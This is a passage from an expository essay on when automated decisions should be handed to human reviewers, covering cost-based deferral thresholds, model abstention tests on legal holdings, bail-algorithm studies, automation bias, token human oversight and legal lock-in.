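Suppose a review costs 20 dollars and reviewers get 5% of cases wrong.

| Cost of an error (dollars) | Calculation | Defer when confidence is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 − 0.05 − 1 = −0.05 | Never |
| 100 | 1 − 0.05 − 0.2 = 0.75 | 75% |
| 1,000 | 1 − 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.93 | 93% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 − 0.05 − 0.00002 = 0.94998 | About 95% |

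Reviewing a 20-dollar fine is never worth the money, because the review costs as much as the mistake it would correct. If a city doubts such a fine, it would do better to cancel it.

The cut-off rises with the stakes, but it never passes 95%, because the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time. If an error costs a million dollars and the software is 97% likely to be right, the expected costs are:

Software decides: 0.03 × 1,000,000 = 30,000 dollars

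Person decides: 20 + 0.05 × 1,000,000 = 50,020 dollars

When the stakes are high, a review costs little by comparison, but the reviewer's mistakes cost more. So if the software errs less than the person, high stakes don't justify passing the case to a person on grounds of accuracy. Someone who wants a person to decide for the sake of mercy or responsibility can add a value for that to the calculation. In this case the value would have to exceed 20,020 dollars to justify the review, and many people would refuse to put a price on it.

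The human error rate also varies. Cases that are hard for software are often hard for people too, and if reviewers get 30% of ambiguous jokes wrong, the highest sensible cut-off for those jokes is 70%. Reviewers make more mistakes when they are busy. Suppose an agency raises its cut-off out of caution and doubles the queue without hiring anyone. If the hurried reviewers get 12% of cases wrong, the highest sensible cut-off falls from 95% to 88%, and the agency should have left many of the extra cases with the software.

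### Why confidence is a poor sign of a hard case

The deferral rule works only if p is accurate. Software that reports 97% confidence but is right 85% of the time will keep many cases that it should pass on. Engineers can test for this when they know the right answers. A harder problem is that the confidence score may measure something other than what makes the case hard.

Suppose a platform asks 100 lawyers whether a post is a threat, and 55 say yes. If the platform trains a classifier on all 100 answers, the classifier can learn to give such posts a score near 0.55, which marks them as contested. But if the platform keeps only the majority's answer, the label is "threat" and the classifier may learn to return 0.99. That score could predict the majority's answer very well, but it hides the fact that 45 lawyers disagreed. Language models can be similarly one-sided on questions that divide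 lawyers. In cases that had split the Supreme Court, they usually sided with the majority.

Confidence also says little about absurd results and grave stakes. Software may be 99.9% sure that an ambulance is a vehicle, and be right.

Language models often fail to answer "none of these" when that is the right answer. Demir (2026) tested this in *Commit or Abstain?* with CaseHOLD, a set of passages from American court opinions that each cite an earlier case. The model must pick which of five short statements, called holdings, describes what the earlier case decided. Demir added "none of these" as a sixth option and made it the correct answer in 1,670 of the 5,314 items by replacing the true holding with a similar one from another case.

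Six language models, run at their lowest reasoning settings, still chose a holding in 38% to 86% of those 1,670 items. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best and GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, did worst. More reasoning might help, though Demir cites earlier work in which training models to reason sometimes made them worse at abstaining. He thinks models guess partly because of how developers train and grade them, since a guess sometimes gets credit but admitting uncertainty rarely does.

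He also tested four "decision models", a new type of model that returns a probability for each option instead of text. The most cautious, Jev, wrongly chose a holding in 30% of the items that had no right one. But it also answered "none" in 26% of the items where the right holding was present, while every ordinary language model did so in fewer than 8%. A lawyer who used Jev would waste time looking for authorities that were already on the page. Demir also cites a study in which Jev's confidence stayed high when it had no relevant information, so its confidence is not always informative.

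When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model from Perplexity agreed with it, wrong citations fell from 18.4% of items to 9.4%, but needless reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. That is 9.0 fewer wrong citations and 9.7 more needless reviews per hundred items. Requiring both models to agree is therefore worthwhile if a wrong citation is at least 8% worse than a needless review, and in a court filing it is usually far worse.

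A platform could use disagreement between models to find contested cases, much as disagreement between lower courts attracts the Supreme Court's attention. But agreement between models is weak evidence that their answer is right. In one item from Demir's test, all six language models picked the same wrong holding. The test is also easier than most hard cases, since every item has a correct answer.

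A more direct method is to predict where a person would do better. In 2018, David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed that software could learn this from past cases that record both the right answer and what a person decided. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed the mathematics further in 2020. Training penalises the system for its own mistakes on cases it keeps and for the person's mistakes on cases it passes on.

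Suppose software is right about 70% of blurry photographs and 90% of sarcastic posts, while reviewers are right about 60% and 97%. Software that deferred when its confidence was low would send reviewers the photographs, which they judge less accurately than it does. Software trained to defer when reviewers are more likely to be right would send them the sarcastic posts instead. But this training requires correct answers, and when values conflict there may be none. The software also learns the weaknesses of particular reviewers, so it may become less reliable when they leave.

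### Judges who overrule the score

Bail decisions are the best test of whether people improve on software, because the judge's task is fairly narrow. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where the law directs judges to release most defendants while minimizing missed court dates and new arrests. Judges receive a recommendation to release or detain, based on a risk score, and often overrule it.

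Comparing judges with the algorithm is difficult because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Strict judges also have an unfair advantage because they release only the safest defendants. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They estimated the missing outcomes from similar defendants whom more lenient judges had released, which was possible because cases reach judges more or less at random.

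Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm alone at the same release rates. When they overruled the algorithm, about 90% of judges did worse than it and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all judges would have done better by choosing at random.

The better and worse judges had similar years of experience and used the information in the score in much the same way. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to alarming cases. After hearing the case of a defendant who had been arrested for serious violence while on release, they detained more low-risk people in other cases,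 with no detectable change in misconduct.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, reached a different result in Dane County, Wisconsin. They chose at random whether the judge would see a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment, the scoring sheet that gave Leah 6 points and Martin 4. They counted a decision as an error if the judge released without cash bail somebody who then misbehaved, or required cash bail from somebody who would have behaved without it.

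Nobody can observe the second kind of error, but randomisation makes a comparison possible. Suppose that in every 1,000 cases, G people would behave if released without bail. G is unknown, but it should be about the same with and without the score, because chance decided which cases got one. With invented figures:

| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| Released and behaved | 600 | 605 |
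| Released and misbehaved | 150 | 145 |
| Needless bail | G − 600 | G − 605 |
| Total errors | G − 450 | G − 460 |

In this example, the score prevents ten errors per 1,000 cases, whatever G is. In the real trial, it made no detectable difference to accuracy. Judges who saw the recommendation departed from it in 24% of cases, compared with 30% for judges who didn't see it.

The recommendations alone would have done worse than the judges, mainly by requiring bail from more people who would have behaved without it. A language model deciding alone also did worse than the judges.

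The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so their algorithm could not do worse than judges by being too strict. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the tool's recommendations without adjusting them. In cases where the judge saw no recommendation, the tool would have recommended cash bail in 36% and judges required it in 25%. Some of the tool's errors may therefore come from the threshold local policy set for cash bail, rather than from how well the score ranks defendants. The cities, judges and tools also differed, so neither result shows how a new tool would perform elsewhere.

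Risk scores seem to have changed judges' behaviour less than either their supporters or their critics expected. A review of the research, *Man and Machine* (2026), finds "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions, which fits Virginia's experience. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments on a wider range of tasks and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI and worsen them where the AI was better, perhaps because people who are worse at a task than the AI are poorly placed to judge which of its answers to reject.

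With language models too, good advice may not reliably lead to good decisions. In a 2024 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The trial had only fifty doctors, the model is now old, and the written case summaries left out examining a patient.

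### Following the machine

Automation bias, or following a machine too readily, explains some of these failures. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues demonstrated it in 2023 with 27 radiologists, who classified mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to about 45%, so expertise reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

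Automation bias can make a worthwhile review useless. Suppose software is 70% confident, an error costs 100 dollars, and a reviewer working independently would be wrong 5% of the time. Review cuts the expected cost of errors from 30 dollars to 5, which justifies its price of 20. Now suppose the reviewer copies the software's answer in half of these cases without looking:

0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.175

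The expected cost of errors is now 17.50 dollars, so the review saves 12.50 dollars but costs 20. It would be better to let the software decide alone or to hide its answer from the reviewer.

People may also follow a machine because doing so is safer for them. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received explicit recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in marginal cases by 30% to 40%. According to McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), judges' decisions changed even when the algorithm's predictions did not. Albright suggests that a recommendation reduces the harm a mistake does to the judge, as low risk scores may have done in Virginia.

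Elections seem to have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024) that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual behavior soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct hardly changed. Training about automation bias would do little for these judges, who may have understood the tool well.

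People can also trust software too little. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, warns that judges who follow software's advice in only some cases may be less predictable than judges who don't use it. She points out that people learn how far to trust a machine by watching it fail, but a court can't let it fail on real defendants so that judges can learn. A partial solution is to plant known errors in invented case files, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to keep staff alert.

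### A person for show

Sometimes the person has no power to change the result. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, call this "skeuomorphic humanity", after design features that survive only as ornament, such as the click of a phone camera with no shutter. Their example is a clerk at a vehicle registration office who insists on a paper insurance card and can't make exceptions. The driver sees a human face and naturally thinks a good argument might help.

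They also describe the reverse, "faux automation", in which people secretly do work that customers think a machine does. Expensify, an app for expense claims, used human workers to read handwritten receipts. In both cases the person affected can't tell whom to persuade, and voters can't judge whether they are comfortable with automation because they can't see where it is used. The objection is to the deception, so a doctor who gives a patient a machine's diagnosis may be acting kindly, as long as she doesn't pretend it is her own.

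A powerless person can also be useful to the institution as someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" because the person absorbs the damage from a failure they could do little to prevent.

In a 2022 review of 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms, the legal scholar Ben Green concluded that people mostly can't do the supervising the policies expect, and that the policies do harm by making faulty tools look acceptable. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the tool suits the decision and that people can oversee it. The public or its representatives would then review the evidence.

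Green's conclusion may be too pessimistic about individuals, since one bail judge in ten did improve on the algorithm. But his remedy allows for such judges, because an agency that had them could prove that they do better. Requiring that proof matters more than deciding how good people's judgment is in general, and most laws on human oversight don't require it.

### What makes a review worth having

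The better bail judges appear to have succeeded by using relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, so a reviewer who sees only the software's inputs is much less likely to improve on its decisions. Calling the woman who wrote the post, or her sister, may help a reviewer more than rereading the post.

Reviewers also need enough time for each case, which an agency can check by dividing their working hours by the number of files. A reviewer with 200 files and an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. That may be enough to spot a joke but not to reconstruct somebody's income over a year.

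Reviewers must be able to overrule the software in practice as well as on paper. An agency could require a short reason whether they agree or disagree with the software, while Chinese courts reportedly require one only for disagreement. It could also ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the software's answer. But that may not be enough, because people who decide first may use the software only to justify their decision, as the judges in Shenzhen did.

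Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, distinguish reviewers by what they can do. A driver using a route planner might only be able to accept or reject one route, might choose from several at the end, or might answer questions during planning about when to leave and where to stop. The researchers argue that the last arrangement gives the most scope for human judgment and reveals more about how the machine is working, but it makes responsibility harder to assign because the person and the machine have both shaped the result. Their mathematical argument concerns what each arrangement makes possible, and a bored driver could still answer every question without thinking.

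Angelova and colleagues suggest a more controversial step, which is to learn from the most skilled judges and limit the discretion of the least skilled. Identifying them is harder than it sounds. If about 16% of released defendants misbehave, the rate among 100 defendants will typically vary by nearly 4 percentage points through luck alone:

√(0.16 × 0.84 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.037

That is more than the average gap of 2.4 points between the judges and the algorithm. A court would need many hundreds of cases from each judge to rank the judges with much confidence, and acting on the ranking might compromise judicial independence. It would be safer to tell judges privately how their decisions turned out, which many never learn.

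### Rules that stop changing

Even if people review individual cases well, the rules might still be out of date. Crootof calls this "technological-legal lock-in". Common law changes gradually, as judges treat each new case a little differently and younger judges replace older ones. Code stays the same until somebody has the budget and permission to change it, and a model trained on old decisions repeats old attitudes.

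When social attitudes shift, a rule can begin to produce results that seem unfair in a large share of ordinary cases. Crootof argues that human reviewers may not correct this, because hybrid systems usually ask people to handle exceptions and these cases don't look like exceptions. Reviewers may also come to see the software's categories as the natural way to think about the problem, especially if they have had little practice deciding without the software.

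She grants that lock-in can be deliberate and useful, since a society may want to make some protections hard to change. But she worries that private companies will often choose what becomes fixed, and that today's legislators will bind later ones without meaning to.

Language models have weakened the technical side of her argument, because a city can now change how a system treats ambulances by rewriting a sentence of its instructions. That flexibility is also a danger, since a supplier that replaces its model may alter thousands of decisions overnight without anyone having voted for a new rule.

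If reviewers lean towards the software's answers and engineers train the next version on the reviewers' decisions, the software's old answers will look like independent human judgments in the training data. Deferral makes this problem worse, because people make no new decisions on the cases the software keeps. An agency could have people decide a random sample of all its cases without seeing the software's answers. This would cost 20 dollars a case at the price used earlier, and it would show how often the software is wrong and whether people's views of the easy cases have begun to change.
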